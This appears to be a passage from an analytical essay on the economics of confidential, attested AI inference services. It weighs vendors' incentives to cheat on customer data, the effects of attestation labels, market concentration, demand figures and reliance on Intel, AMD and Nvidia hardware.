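| Attestation on an independent cloud | $30,000 | Yes | 3.75% |
| Attestation on the vendor's own server, $1,000 attack | $99,000 | No | 12.4% |
| The same attack, plus $30,000 for an engineer | $69,000 | Yes | 8.6% |

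The calculation assumes that the cloud company doesn't help the vendor cheat, that buyers' software checks the evidence, and that the published program has no back door. As before, it also assumes that a vendor caught cheating loses all its future profit. The $30,000 is illustrative, but honesty would be more profitable than cheating at any amount up to $80,000.

The chance of being caught matters more. At the 1% assumed earlier for secret misuse, the vendor's expected loss from cheating would be only $8,000, and cheating would be more profitable than honesty in every row of the table. If the chance were 15%, the expected loss would be $120,000, and honesty would be more profitable in every row, even without attestation. Public logs, canaries and outside testers like Miller could raise the chance of catching a vendor that cheats.

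Attestation can also weaken the vendor's incentive to be honest by reducing its profit. If slow software costs the vendor $185,000 a year, its profit falls to $15,000 and the amount at stake to $6,000. It would then gain from misusing even the $30,000 of data it can still access. Tuning the software therefore helps protect the buyer as well as the vendor's profit.

### Would the label attract bad vendors?

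Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without one. An attestation label could have the same problem if dishonest vendors can earn it as cheaply as honest ones.

Vendors using attestation on an independent cloud can't take customers' data. Honest and dishonest vendors both pay for the slowdown and the engineering, but a dishonest one also gives up $70,000 of data it could have taken. Attestation therefore costs a dishonest vendor more, which should discourage it from applying. A privacy seal didn't have this effect because the website could still do whatever it had done before.

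A dishonest vendor that uses its own server pays only for the attack. The attestation label could make cheating more profitable, because customers who trust it may send more sensitive documents. If the data became worth $200,000 instead of $100,000, the chance of being caught would have to reach 25% before honesty became more profitable.

No public case shows a vendor using attestation to lure buyers, but vendors' advertising already goes further than their evidence. Phala's *Private Inference* promises "By construction, no logs." In August, Bednar found that Phala's gateway settings allowed public logs. Phala may have changed them since, but a buyer who saw only the slogan would not have known to ask about them. A useful label would have to name at least the host and the measurement that an outsider reviewed.

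### Easier entry, but little to charge for

With attestation on an independent cloud, the small vendor can access only $30,000 worth of data. It then needs a yearly profit of $75,000 for honesty to be the more profitable choice, compared with $250,000 without attestation. A much younger firm could meet that threshold, so attestation lowers the barrier to entry. The engineering cost offsets part of this benefit, because a newcomer has few customers to spread it across.

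Large companies can also offer the same protection. When Tinfoil launched, one commenter predicted that the biggest cloud companies would quickly take over the market, and another pointed out that Google gets large discounts on GPUs. The founders agreed that the technology "will become (and should be) commoditized", and expected to compete on security and ease of use. They also hoped to sell their software to smaller cloud companies that wanted to keep up.

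Events since then mostly support the commenters. Cohere gives its existing customers encryption free, and on the same day it announced a merger worth roughly $20 billion with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Kerner quotes Cohere's chief executive promoting the combined company as "secure and governable enough to trust". A small vendor can hardly charge extra for what a company that size includes in the price.

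A small vendor's customers are best protected when the servers belong to a large independent cloud, but the vendor then depends on a company that can rent the same machines to anyone or start a competing service. A vendor that buys its own servers avoids this dependence but loses much of the benefit of attestation.

Small vendors also compete closely with one another. Phala's service uses one format for evidence from its own machines and those of six other vendors, including Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Chutes. The shared format makes it easier for a new vendor to find customers, but it also lets customers switch to whichever vendor charges least. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a vendor with no profit margin has little reason to protect its reputation.

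Small vendors could survive by serving buyers that large vendors neglect. They can host new open models quickly, publish all their code, or offer models with fewer restrictions, as Phala does with its "uncensored" versions. Attestation gets buyers to consider a small vendor, but they would need another reason to choose it.

### How many people use it

Public figures suggest that demand is still small. According to an OpenRouter count that Phala displays, Phala served 648,000 tokens on the marketplace on 11 November 2026. OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion a day. Even if all of Phala's tokens had been GLM 5.3 output, they would have brought in less than $3.

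That day was probably not typical. Phala says it has served more than 18 billion tokens for OpenRouter, which would take 76 years at 648,000 a day, so its traffic must once have been much higher. OpenRouter apparently disconnected Phala during HD Moore's canary tests that autumn, which may explain the drop. Phala also sells directly to customers and reports 12 million tokens a day from another partner, OODA AI. But Miller estimates that TEE-based hosts handle only a small share of OpenRouter's traffic, which also suggests a small market.

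Legal recognition of attestation could increase demand by giving buyers a reason to pay for it even if they don't understand it. NVIDIA says confidential computing helps organisations comply with regulation, and links to US health-privacy rules and Article 32 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk" and mentions encryption but not attestation. A vendor would still have to persuade a regulator or an insurer that its evidence counts.

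### Dependence on the chip makers

Attestation moves much of the buyer's trust from the vendor to Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Bednar thinks this is a good trade, because none of these companies has a good reason to risk its reputation to help a small vendor forge evidence.

That seems right about deliberate fraud, but customers punish carelessness only if they can go elsewhere. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, neither company planned a fix, and AI vendors still build services on their chips. Buyers have even less choice of GPU. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described Nvidia's as the only GPU-style TEE then entering large-scale use.

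Nvidia's design is closed, so even specialists can't explain some of its behavior. Verma and Drean found that some delays on Blackwell roughly doubled when a machine used more than one GPU, and could only say that Nvidia would know why. Yin and Wang found that on a B300 server, the customer's attestation doesn't cover the host-run software that controls the connections between GPUs, or the routes that software sets up. The largest models need several GPUs, so this gap affects buyers who want to check the most expensive models.

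Concentration also means that if someone finds a serious flaw in a widely used chip, every vendor that relies on it is exposed at the same time, including the honest ones. A dishonest vendor, by contrast, harms its own customers, who can move to another. Dividing work among five attested vendors protects a buyer if one of them cheats or goes bankrupt, but not against the chip maker's mistakes if all five use the same chips.
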